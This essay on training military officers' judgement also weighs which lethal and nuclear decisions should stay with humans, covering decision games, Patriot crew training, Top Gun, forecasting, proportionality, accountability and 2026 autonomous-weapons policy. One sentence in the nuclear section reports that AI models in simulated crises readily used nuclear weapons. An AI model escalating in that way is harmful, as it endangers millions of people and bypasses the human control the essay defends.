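Officers often say that judgement comes with experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when this is true. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had long studied experts whose intuition was very good. They were surprised to agree on most points.

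On one account, intuition is recognition. Something in a situation calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This works only if the situation contains signs that reliably indicate what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A nurse on a newborn ward can learn to spot an infection before the blood test shows it, because the signs exist and she soon finds out whether she was right. Someone who picks shares has hardly any such signs to learn. Both may feel equally sure, so confidence is a poor guide to whose intuition to trust.

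Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century doctor who had intuitions about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as activities where good moves reliably improve the odds but don't guarantee success. They mention warfare only as an example, and the claim is hard to square with Lindsay's argument that war lacks the stable patterns machines need. Both views could be right about different decisions. An infantry attack across open ground against machine guns probably goes much the same way each time. Predicting whether a government will give in after a month of bombing is more like the long-term political forecasting that Kahneman and Klein consider almost impossible. If so, experience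 helps a battalion commander more than it helps a strategist.

Peacetime makes both conditions hard to meet. An officer may go a whole career without facing a real enemy, and may leave a post before anyone finds out whether a decision made there was sound. Exercises partly make up for this, but an umpire decides who won. If umpires usually reward the boldest plan, officers will conclude that bold plans work, which may be as misleading as the typhoid doctor's feedback.

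Expertise in one task also doesn't guarantee expertise in another. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts may be poor at spotting fraud. Practice in a particular kind of decision, such as when to commit a reserve, is therefore more promising than a course in general judgement.

Some decisions may not be worth training people for. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage when the signs are weak, because they use the signs more consistently than people do. Where a formula is available and conditions are stable, an armed force would do better to use it and spend the training time on something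 else.

### How experts decide without comparing options

Klein's account of how experts decide began with a study of firefighters, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 experienced fire officers, mostly about one difficult incident each, and examined 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. They found signs that the officer had compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12 per cent of these points. At more than 80 per cent, the officer had recognised a familiar type of situation and done what usually works in it.

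The researchers called this a recognition-primed decision. Suppose a platoon commander comes under fire from a farmhouse and recognises a small rearguard trying to delay the advance. That suggests a usual response, which is to keep the defenders' heads down with one section and send another round the side. The commander imagines carrying it out and sees that the second section would have to cross a bare field. If smoke would solve the problem, the commander adds smoke and gives the order. If it wouldn't, the commander imagines the next most likely response. The commander considers plans one at a time instead of drawing up a list and scoring them.

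The researchers report on a USDA Forest Service page that about 80 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute. The firefighters said at first that they never made decisions and simply followed procedures. Experts asked to separate rules from judgement may likewise describe a decision as routine because it feels routine, even though nobody has written the rule and a beginner couldn't follow it.

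The study describes how experienced people decide but doesn't show that they decide well. The officers were recalling events, some from years before, and the researchers often had to infer what the alternatives had been.

DeWees and colleagues want officers to learn decision science, which makes alternatives, probabilities and values explicit. Klein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training in analytical methods improved decisions when people had enough time, but there was no evidence that it helped when time was short. A planning staff with two days to decide could therefore benefit from such a course, but a crew with one minute needs enough practice to recognise many situations.

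### Decision games on paper

The cheapest way to build that stock is to play tactical decision games. ShadowBox Training's *Observations on Nine Months of Decision-Making Training* (2021), by a company that sells decision training, describes how they work. The player gets a map and a few paragraphs of text and plays a commander with a mission, some troops and incomplete information about the enemy. Then something unexpected happens, and the player has to make a new plan on the spot.

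For example, a captain is moving a company to relieve a unit at a bridge. The captain receives a message that the unit has already withdrawn, and scouts report enemy vehicles at a ford three kilometres downstream. The captain has five minutes to write orders. No rule determines the right orders, because the captain has to decide whether the bridge still matters.

Such games need little equipment. ShadowBox Training began one series in 2020 because COVID had closed a university campus and an instructor wanted a cadet to get at least some military training.

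Structured feedback is harder to provide because experts usually debate the players' orders and seldom score them, as Biggs and Anderson (2025) explain in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*. A fluent captain may win the debate with a poor plan. Without scores, an academy also can't tell whether its students have improved between their first game and their fiftieth. Armed forces have played these games for decades, but the effect on decisions in the field isn't well established.

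Kahneman and Klein recommend another quick exercise, the premortem. A planning team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People can think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and juniors may find it easier to raise doubts when everyone has to. A headquarters could use the method on plans written by software, although officers who didn't work on a plan may find its weak points harder to see.

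### Drills in noticing what matters

The U.S. Army's Think Like a Commander programme deals with the scoring problem by narrowing the task. An officer watches a short presentation of a developing battle, then lists everything that should influence the commander's next decision. The officer compares the list with one that experienced commanders drew up, discusses the differences with a coach, and tries again with a new situation. The designers treated thinking as something people can drill, like shooting or a tennis serve.

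Shadrick and Lussier's *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* found significant gains in officers' ability to analyse a situation quickly and pick out the critical information. This ability is part of judgement, because an officer who never thinks about the civilians on the road can't weigh their safety against speed.

However, the assessment measures what officers notice, and an officer can notice everything relevant and still choose badly. The exercises also taught the habits that the assessment measured, so the gains may be smaller on an unfamiliar task or under fire. In related U.S. Army research, officers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan did better on a test of adaptive thinking than those who hadn't, and scores rose with rank. This suggests that such tests measure something officers also learn on operations, although scores may rise with rank simply because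 people who were already good at it are more likely to be promoted.

### The Navy's research after 1988

After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the U.S. Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers worked with whole teams as well as individuals, because a ship's captain bases decisions on what several other people report.

In one of the programme's experiments, published in 1999, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to recognise rising stress and change how they communicated, for instance by passing on information before anyone asked for it. In a simulator, the trained teams improved on their earlier performance and did better than a control group. This evidence is stronger than that for most of the methods here because the experiment had a control group, though a simulator can't reproduce the fear of a real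 attack.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that, after more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded that crews needed practice in adapting to situations outside their drills and that ships had to train teams as teams. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) adds that operators with marginal skills can't build an adequate picture of the situation however good their equipment is. This suggests that better software won't make up for inexperienced staff.

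The Army was slow to apply the Navy's conclusions. Its own inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also criticised the crews' rote drills. Hawley and Mares then watched a unit learn to use new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews didn't reach the required standard, a problem the Army would have missed if it had counted only course attendance.

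### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) later turned experts' experience into exercises to teach Patriot crews judgement, as described in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. They began by observing existing courses. Training was still mostly procedural, and when crews did badly, instructors reran the same scenario or a close variation. Experts told the researchers that better decisions would come with experience, but didn't specify which experiences or skills.

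The researchers therefore asked 26 people with Patriot expertise to describe situations that had forced them to think. They identified nine types of situation from the answers. In one, the computer has classified a missile wrongly. In another, a fault appears while enemy aircraft are approaching, and the crew must decide whether to repair the system first or fight with what still works. The researchers built these situations into five computer modules about a fictional war in the south-eastern United States. Trainees looked at a series of still radar pictures, chose or ranked their responses and marked the facts that had influenced them.

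Experts often disagreed, so the researchers had a panel of four agree on a ranking for each problem. The program then measured how far a trainee's ranking was from the panel's:

$$D=\sum_i (u_i-e_i)^2$$

where $u_i$ is the rank that the trainee gave to option $i$, and $e_i$ is the rank that the experts gave it. In one example, the largest possible distance was 26. A trainee who swapped the experts' first and third priorities had a distance of 8, or 31 per cent of the maximum, which the program described as "related" to the experts' answer. Anything below 20 per cent counted as "similar".

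This gives trainees quick feedback on problems without a single right answer, but it also rewards them for agreeing with four experts. Some soldiers argued with the experts' reasoning, and two became visibly frustrated. The soldiers who objected may have been mistaken, or they may have been exercising the independent judgement that the training was meant to develop. Graves and colleagues suggest that an instructor could turn such disagreements into a useful discussion.

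Twenty soldiers tried the modules, for an average of two hours and 13 minutes. Afterwards they rated their own skill in 11 areas from 0 to 7, once as it had been before the training and once as it was now. Eighteen gave usable ratings. The average rating rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six. The table shows some of these averages.

| Area | Before | After | Significant? |
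|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work and task priorities | 3.9 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Anticipating what a hostile formation intends | 4.4 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Anticipating missile launches by enemy aircraft | 4.8 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Acting when the computer classifies an object wrongly | 3.7 | 4.3 | No |
| Acting against a coordinated attack on the battery | 3.0 | 3.5 | No |

These figures are very weak evidence that the training worked. People who have just spent two hours on a course tend to think they learned something, and these soldiers gave both ratings at the end. There was no comparison group. Testing 11 areas raises the chance that some will appear significant by chance, and none of the six would pass the simplest correction for this. The area most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, acting on a wrong classification, narrowly missed significance even without a correction.

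The soldiers' exercise scores don't show whether the training worked either. They averaged 76 per cent in the first module and between 42 and 53 per cent in the last three, but the later modules were harder, so the fall doesn't show that anyone got worse. To measure learning, the researchers would have needed to set equally hard problems before and after the training. For comparison, they could then have given the second problem to soldiers who had spent the two hours on ordinary drills.

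For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do. They ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works highest and automation bias near the bottom. Warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than the others did. People may need to know a system well before they can see how it might mislead them. If so, part of what looks like training in judgement should be technical instruction. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven kinds of training based on the interviews but didn't test them.

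### Opponents who fight back

A live opponent creates many surprises that nobody has to script in advance. The best-known example is the U.S. Navy Fighter Weapons School, or Top Gun, which opened in 1969 after disappointing results over Vietnam. Instructors flew small, agile aircraft in the style of North Vietnamese pilots. After each mock fight, they reviewed it with the trainees move by move.

According to figures that a Defense Science Board task force published in 2001, the U.S. Navy shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one it lost in air combat over Vietnam before the bombing pause of 1968, and about 12.5 after fighting resumed. The Navy had opened its Topgun school during the pause. The U.S. Air Force had no such school, and its ratio stayed at about 2. This is unusually good evidence for military training because it comes from combat and includes a rough comparison group.

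The school probably didn't cause the whole change. The Navy also had better missiles by 1972, and ships offshore gave its pilots better warning of approaching fighters. The Air Force flew different missions and met a different mix of enemy aircraft. The ratio of 12.5 came from only 25 victories and 2 losses, so one more loss would have cut it to about 8. The Navy didn't assign pilots to the school at random, and many of those who fought had learned its lessons second-hand from graduates in their squadrons.

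Air combat also suits this kind of training very well. A mock fight lasts minutes, both sides know who won, and they can fly another the same day. An army division may need weeks to prepare one exercise, and its commander may make only a few big decisions in it. Much of what Top Gun taught was how to handle an aircraft and its weapons, so its results may be weak evidence about how to train a staff to choose between two towns.

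Crews need close instruction as well as an opponent. Hawley and colleagues argue that people improve through deliberate practice, in which an instructor chooses the problem, watches closely and corrects mistakes. They observed that much air defence training in units was closer to free play, with crews working through a scenario without close supervision. They also warn against simply adding the surprises of 2003 to the scenarios, because those were examples of a wider class and the next one will be different.

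### Forecasting

The strongest evidence that a short course can improve people's judgement, in the everyday sense, comes from forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project took part in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as a government falling by a given date. The project randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events had happened before and averaging several estimates.

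The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to an event that then occurs scores $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that trained forecasters' scores were between 6 and 11 per cent better than untrained forecasters' in each of the four years.

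That is a large benefit for an hour's training, and because volunteers were assigned to it at random, it can't be explained by better forecasters choosing the training. The volunteers answered new questions all year, so the benefit carried over to cases the module hadn't covered. But they were well educated and interested in world affairs, had days to think, and eventually learned the answer to every question. An officer under attack may be as well educated but lacks the other advantages.

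Forecasting is also the part of a decision that DeWees and colleagues would give to machines. A commander with a better estimate of whether a bridge will hold must still judge how many lives the bridge is worth. Training in forecasting is nevertheless useful to people who have to check a machine's estimates. A planner who knows how often similar river crossings have failed is more likely to question a program that gives a new one a 99 per cent chance of success.

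In the earlier worked example, training that halved officers' errors in unfamiliar cases cut the total cost from 121.8 to 89.8. If it cut those errors by only a tenth, the total would be 115.4. The Brier score isn't an error rate, so comparing it with these figures is loose, but none of the methods here has been shown to halve officers' errors in unfamiliar cases.

### AI in military education

Recent writing on AI in staff colleges consists mostly of plans. The most ambitious is CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education*, in which Benjamin Jensen proposes turning U.S. Army schools into "battle labs". Students would spend much less time in lectures and much more fighting each other and AI agents that follow an enemy's doctrine. An AI opponent could in principle give every captain a hundred battles a year, which no army could provide with live troops. But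 students would get poor practice if the AI fought in ways no real enemy would, because they would learn to beat the program instead of the enemy.

Jensen also wants the schools to record students' plans and criticisms and use the best of them to train AI agents for headquarters. If this worked, the exercises that taught officers judgement would also help machines take over more of it. The scheme would need new computing equipment and technical staff alongside the existing teachers. Someone would also have to decide which plans were best, which has been a weak point of decision games for decades.

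Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, says that courses for planners of large operations are not yet designed to teach the use of AI. He proposes planning exercises with simulations, after which students must take time to reflect on how much they relied on the software. This reflection resembles the review after a Top Gun fight, but a planning exercise has no clear winner from which to begin the discussion.

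Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education* (November 2026), are more concerned about what AI may do to learning. One risk they describe is that students never learn to work without software. Their examples come mainly from civilian education, including a study in which learners who relied on AI alone retained less. They suggest ways for teachers to use AI in the classroom while keeping students thinking.

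These proposals are reasonable, but none is evidence that officers taught with AI make better decisions. A staff college could test this fairly cheaply by having half of its classes, chosen at random, practise against an AI opponent while the rest spent the same hours on ordinary decision games. Both groups would then plan without software against a human opponent they had not met, and examiners would grade the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

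### Comparing the methods

| Method | Best evidence | Main cost | Transfer to new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision games | Long use, seldom scored | An instructor's time | Not established |
| Think Like a Commander | Gains in spotting critical information | Coaches and expert answers | Plausible for similar battles |
| TADMUS team training | An experiment with a control group | Simulators and whole teams | Shown only in a simulator |
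| Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer | Eighteen soldiers' own ratings | Experts' time to write scenarios | Not measured |
| Top Gun | Combat results with other possible causes | Aircraft, fuel and skilled opponents | Training carried over to combat, by an unknown amount |
| Forecasting course | Random assignment over four years | Less than an hour per person | Shown for new forecasts |
| AI opponents | Proposals | Computing and technical staff | Unknown |

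The forecasting course has the best evidence and is among the cheapest methods, but it trains officers to predict, not to choose aims. Top Gun comes closest to the conditions of war and costs far more. An armed force with little money would do well to give every officer the forecasting course and frequent decision games, and to start scoring the games. It could then reserve opposed exercises for the posts where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

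### What more experience would cost

Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that turning a beginner into an entry-level expert in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000. These totals depend on what counts as an expert, and Kahneman and Klein note that most skills take less time to learn than master-level chess. But the estimates suggest that a two-hour course can provide only a small part of the training needed.

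Hawley and colleagues also compared how long different organisations took to qualify people for similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| American air traffic controller on long-distance routes | 28 to 40 months |

These figures date from 2006, and the longer periods include time spent working in a unit or control centre. Israel used the same Patriot system and trained its officers for nearly four times as long, so the system itself didn't require short training. The comparison doesn't show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

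Longer training takes people out of other work. If a force has $N$ posts to fill, training lasts $t$ months and each person then serves $s$ months in the post, the number in training at any time is

$$T=\frac{N\,t}{s}$$

If a force has 100 posts and each person serves three years in post, nine months' training means that 25 people are in training at any one time. Training that lasts 31 months raises that number to 86, so the force needs 61 more people to fill the same posts, though some of them would be doing useful work while they learned. If everyone then stayed in post for six years, the number in training would fall from 86 to 43. Leaving people in post longer is therefore one of the ways to get more expertise with fewer extra people, and it also gives them more experience. However, it would slow their progress through the variety of posts that armed forces usually expect future commanders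 to have held.

A shortage of good instructors may limit training more than a shortage of money. The academy for American air traffic controllers used about two instructors per student in practical sessions, one to coach and one to check skills. If the force in the example ran a four-month course with the same ratio, it would have about 11 students at a time and need about 22 instructors. These would have to be among its best operators, whom commanders least want to release. Retired operators could fill some of the posts, as retired controllers do at the academy.

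To gain experience, people also need posts in which they make decisions. Graves and colleagues found that some deployments added rules and permissions so exact that Patriot crews had few decisions left to make. There may have been good reasons for those rules after 2003, but soldiers can't practise judgement in a job that doesn't let them use it. A force that tightens control over its junior officers while asking them to develop better judgement will have to give them that practice elsewhere.

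Officers could use time saved by automation for some of this training. If software saved an officer an hour on each of 220 working days a year, 5,000 hours of practice would take almost 23 years, so the saved time can't replace long initial training. But it would be enough for about 100 sessions a year of the same length as the Patriot trainer's, which is far more practice in making decisions than most staff officers are likely to get now.

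No armed force appears to have published figures showing that it moved hours saved by automation into training. The U.S. Army instead cut training for its Patriot crews after 1991. Hawley and colleagues warn that automation often makes preparing for a job more demanding. A force that counts on automation to shorten its courses may therefore have no saved hours left for training its officers.

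## Which decisions should people keep even where machines perform better?

Software may stay better than officers at some tasks however long the officers train. Whether it should then take over those tasks depends on the kind of objection people have. Some objections are about performance, such as Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft, and these no longer apply once a better machine arrives. An objection that machines should not do the task at all has to hold even against a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the best available officer. People arguing about autonomous weapons often shift from one kind of objection to the other. To separate them, it helps to imagine that this better machine exists, with test results that everybody accepts, and see which objections remain.

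### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of armed conflict places three duties on people who plan or order an attack. They must distinguish fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and may not aim at civilians. They must not carry out attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, a rule called proportionality. They must also take precautions by verifying the target as far as feasible, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

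The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, holds that people must make these judgements themselves. In its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC says a commander may use software to recognise a target or estimate casualties, but the output can't replace a person's judgement that the target is lawful. It argues that legal duties fall on human beings, who may not hand them to software "however computationally intensive the algorithms may become". This is a "should not" argument because it applies to any future machine.

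The argument establishes that people answer for an attack, but it is less clear that somebody has to judge each attack as it happens. A captain who activates a doctrine statement against cruise missiles has judged a class of attacks beforehand. That seems reasonable for an hour of fighting in the open sea. If the same statement stayed active for a month near a busy airport, it would be hard to argue that the captain had judged the attack that eventually happened.

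The duty to take precautions can also be a reason to use machines. Commanders have to consider the information available to them, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed software may help them do so. If a program reliably spotted families in buildings that analysts had marked as empty, a commander who refused to run it could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. The law might then require commanders to check targets with the software while still reserving the decision to attack for people.

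The ICRC's greatest worry about decision-support systems is that officers will make decisions in name only. When software merges several analyses into one recommendation, the officer decides only whether to trust the software. The ICRC therefore wants officers to be able to check the output against another source and to have enough time to think. It notes that U.S. Army guidance already recognises slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

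### Could someone write proportionality as a rule?

Suppose the workshop in the earlier example is in a town and contains a rocket launcher. The estimate is still three civilian casualties by day and none at night. A strike at noon would certainly destroy the launcher, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it will be gone by midnight. If it escapes, the staff expect it to cause ten casualties among their own soldiers. Waiting until midnight therefore avoids three civilian casualties but adds, on average, 0.4 × 10 = 4 casualties among the soldiers.

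A programmer could turn this into a rule that picks the option with less total harm, counting each civilian casualty as $w$ soldiers. The rule is to strike at noon if

$$3w < 4$$

| Value of $w$ | Harm from striking at noon | Harm from waiting | The rule's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Strike at noon |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | Wait |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Wait |

The result changes when $w$ passes 1.33. No image, casualty table or treaty supplies the value of $w$, so somebody has to choose it, and a commander whose soldiers are within range of the launcher may choose differently from one whose soldiers aren't.

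The rule also differs from the legal test because it minimises total harm. The law requires commanders to judge whether three civilian casualties would be excessive relative to the advantage of hitting this launcher, and whether they could gain a similar advantage with less harm. Reasonable officers could disagree about whether a 60 per cent chance of success tonight offers a similar advantage to certain success at noon. The rule also omits later harm. If the workshop stores the spare pump for the town's water supply, the rule doesn't count anyone who falls ill next month because the strike destroyed it.

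Programmers could add a rule about the pump, just as they could add one about infrared weapons and cloud after DASH 2. A learned system might produce a sensible answer about the pump without such a rule, after training on thousands of decisions by experienced commanders. So the common claim that nobody can program proportionality is probably a "can't do this well" argument, and may stop being true.

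A more lasting difficulty is that nobody can say what the right answer was. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged General Stanislav Galić in 2003, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. Two reasonable commanders can pass that test and still decide differently. Testers can check whether software recognised the launcher and, over many strikes, whether its casualty estimates were accurate, but they can find out whether three casualties were excessive only by asking people. For this step, software could "perform better" only in the sense of agreeing with a panel of commanders more often than the average officer does.

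### Someone to answer for it

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, the title of Stanciuc (2026), suggests that accountability came up again when United Nations (UN) talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026. Suppose a well-tested autonomous weapon hits an ambulance. A court can't punish the program. The engineers followed the standards, and the commander relied on good test results, so perhaps neither did anything wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

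Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reply that there is no gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. They are right that somebody will have signed the order, but a war crimes conviction generally needs more, such as proof that the person intended the harm or knew it would follow. Courts acquit people who kill civilians through an honest mistake, so machines didn't create this problem, though they may make it more common.

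An officer who approves every strike can be held fairly accountable only if they have the authority to limit what the machine does and enough knowledge and time to use that authority. Investigators also need records of what the machine did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 comes close to fitting that description.

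This need remains as machines improve, so it is a reason to keep people responsible. But the accountable person could be the commander who decides where, when and against what the weapon may operate. The argument doesn't by itself require someone to approve each shot.

### Human dignity

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint statement that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, Irish Times, 2026). People who share this view think a person should have to face the decision to kill someone. A program that matches heat and movement to a pattern doesn't consider whether to show mercy.

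An artillery shell doesn't either, and people living near a target would presumably prefer whichever attacker made fewer mistakes. Defenders of the red line can answer that an officer chose to fire the shell at that place and time. The two sides disagree about whether the way an attacker decides can wrong the victim, apart from the result, and no experiment could settle this. Someone who cares only about how many people die will see no reason to keep the human decision if the machine is more accurate.

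In a narrower version of the principle, the ICRC's August 2026 working paper (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are "military objectives by nature". A tank or an incoming missile is military wherever it is, but a farmhouse becomes a military objective only because of how the enemy uses it, and somebody has to judge that use. Ship defences that fire only at missiles would apparently remain legal.

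The proposal doesn't fit the moral argument perfectly, because a tank's crew would die without anyone having considered them as individuals, just as infantry in the open would. Treating tanks differently from infantry makes more sense as a precaution against mistakes, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter without a uniform.

### Starting a war and using nuclear weapons

Software might give a government considering war excellent forecasts of how long it would last and how many people would die. The government would still have to decide whether an island was worth 10,000 lives. Citizens disagree about such things, and in a democracy they can question and remove the leader who decides. That is a reason to leave the decision to a leader, even one who may decide badly. The argument's weak point is that a leader can formally make the decision while relying on a model for everything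 that leads up to it, and voters would find it hard to tell.

Governments come closest to agreeing on the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control it. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft wouldn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban that a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed. A president could therefore make the final decision from a list of targets that AI had prepared.

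People who want humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because a real attack would have been much larger. This is still an argument about performance, since a better program could have applied the same reasoning. A stronger reason is that nobody could establish that a machine was ready, because there are no nuclear exchanges to test it on. In Payne's simulated crises, the models readily used nuclear weapons. A mistake could also kill millions of people before anyone could correct it.

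The opposing argument is that a country may have only minutes to respond before an attack destroys its missiles or kills its leaders. This is a real problem, but submarines that can survive the attack are a safer solution than faster decisions, because they remove much of the need to respond so quickly.

### What it costs to keep people in charge

Commanders may be biased, tired or rushed when they make decisions, though people who argue for human judgement tend to assume they are calm and well informed. Psychologists have documented more than 200 biases in human thinking, such as looking for evidence that confirms what one already believes. In a study published in 2022, Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, and concluded that they make key planning decisions through professional judgement, discretion and intuition. A U.S. Army handbook from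 2023 warns that the longer an operation continues, the more commanders leave out important guidance, because they are tired and short of time. Political leaders have the same weakness, and the advisers who met in the White House on 12 September 2001 had hardly slept.

Bias and tiredness don't automatically justify replacing the commander. Some mental shortcuts help people make good decisions quickly, and software can pick up biases from its training data. Software could instead help the commander by narrowing the choice of plans, drawing diagrams of how a battle might develop, or using a smartwatch to warn a commander who has slept for only three hours. There is still a case for replacement if the commander does worse with this help than the software does alone, which may be true of some of the planning problems in the DASH experiments.

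Some decisions must be made too fast for a person to approve, as the Aegis crews knew. Hepworth and colleagues add that an enemy will jam the radio link a person uses to control a distant machine. The machine must then stop or act alone, and if it stops, the enemy can easily defeat it by jamming.

An opponent may also automate without restraint. According to the Congressional Research Service, some senior American defence leaders have said the United States might have to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do so first. That possibility is a good reason to automate defences against fast attacks, but a much weaker reason to let software decide whether to start a war, because a country gains nothing by making that mistake before its opponent does.

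The most uncomfortable argument is that refusing to automate may kill civilians. Suppose a headquarters considers 1,000 possible targets, 100 of which are civilian. Officers wrongly approve 20 of the 100, and software wrongly approves 10. If each wrong strike kills five people, 50 more people die when officers alone decide than when the software does. Anyone who wants to reserve the decision for people for the sake of dignity has to justify those additional deaths.

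A force with enough time can avoid this choice by requiring both the officer and the software to approve a strike. If their errors were independent, they would both approve only 2 of the 100 civilian targets. Even if officers accepted every target the software wrongly approved, the total would be 10, the same as for the software alone. So if software is better at recognising civilians, forces should let it block strikes before they let it order them.

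Requiring both an officer and the software to approve an attack would let more real targets escape. If officers wrongly reject 90 of the 900 military targets and the software wrongly rejects 45, between 90 and 135 would escape. Some of those targets might go on to kill people. When a missile is about to hit a ship, a second veto could get the crew killed, so the method suits planned strikes much better than air defence.

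### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the usual demand for "meaningful human control" is wrong for war. They define it as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and argue that it gives up the speed and independence that armed forces want from autonomous systems. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which a commander states the mission's purpose, method, intended result and limits, and the machine acts by itself within them. Officers already direct human subordinates this way, under a doctrine called mission command that goes back to the Prussian army. The philosopher Kate Devitt had earlier used "meaningful human command" for something closer to the directives in which patients specify their future medical care.

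Delegating a decision to a machine is safer when the orders are exact. A machine has little to interpret in "Destroy the radars on this list, inside this area, before noon", but nearly everything in "Secure the town". A captain who gave a lieutenant the second order would expect the lieutenant to notice if the situation changed and the captain would no longer want the attack. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines and that intent and initiative apply only in some contexts.

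DeWees and colleagues also consider machines well suited to accepting risk, because machines can quantify it. That seems to confuse estimating a risk with accepting it. Software can estimate a 10 per cent chance of killing a family, but accepting that chance means deciding that the mission is worth it, which is the value trade-off they reserve for people.

If orders are exact, though, meaningful human command is close to what the ICRC wants. Both would have people decide in advance where a weapon may operate and what it may attack. They differ over whether a weapon may target people, and over how much a machine may decide once a commander can no longer reach it.

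### Policy at the end of 2026

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang points out that nobody has clearly defined "appropriate". The Senate draft would make the requirement more specific: operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

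The presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive also requires yearly reviews after that, CSIS reports. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops from the risks of such a quick rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). By late September the government hadn't published the new version.

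In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

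The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an elected government should decide how to fight, and that a commander can't plan around a supplier's veto. Anthropic can argue that a manufacturer knows where its product is unreliable. "Any lawful use" also provides little protection if the law is unclear, and governments have so far failed to agree on a treaty to clarify it.

The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from a draft text on AI weapons at UN talks in Geneva in September. The Chinese news agency Xinhua relayed the report in Tan (谭, 2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. One safeguard would have required people to review targets identified by AI before a strike, and another would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably. The existing American directive contains similar provisions, so the United States was apparently unwilling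 to accept in an international text some of the requirements it already set for itself.

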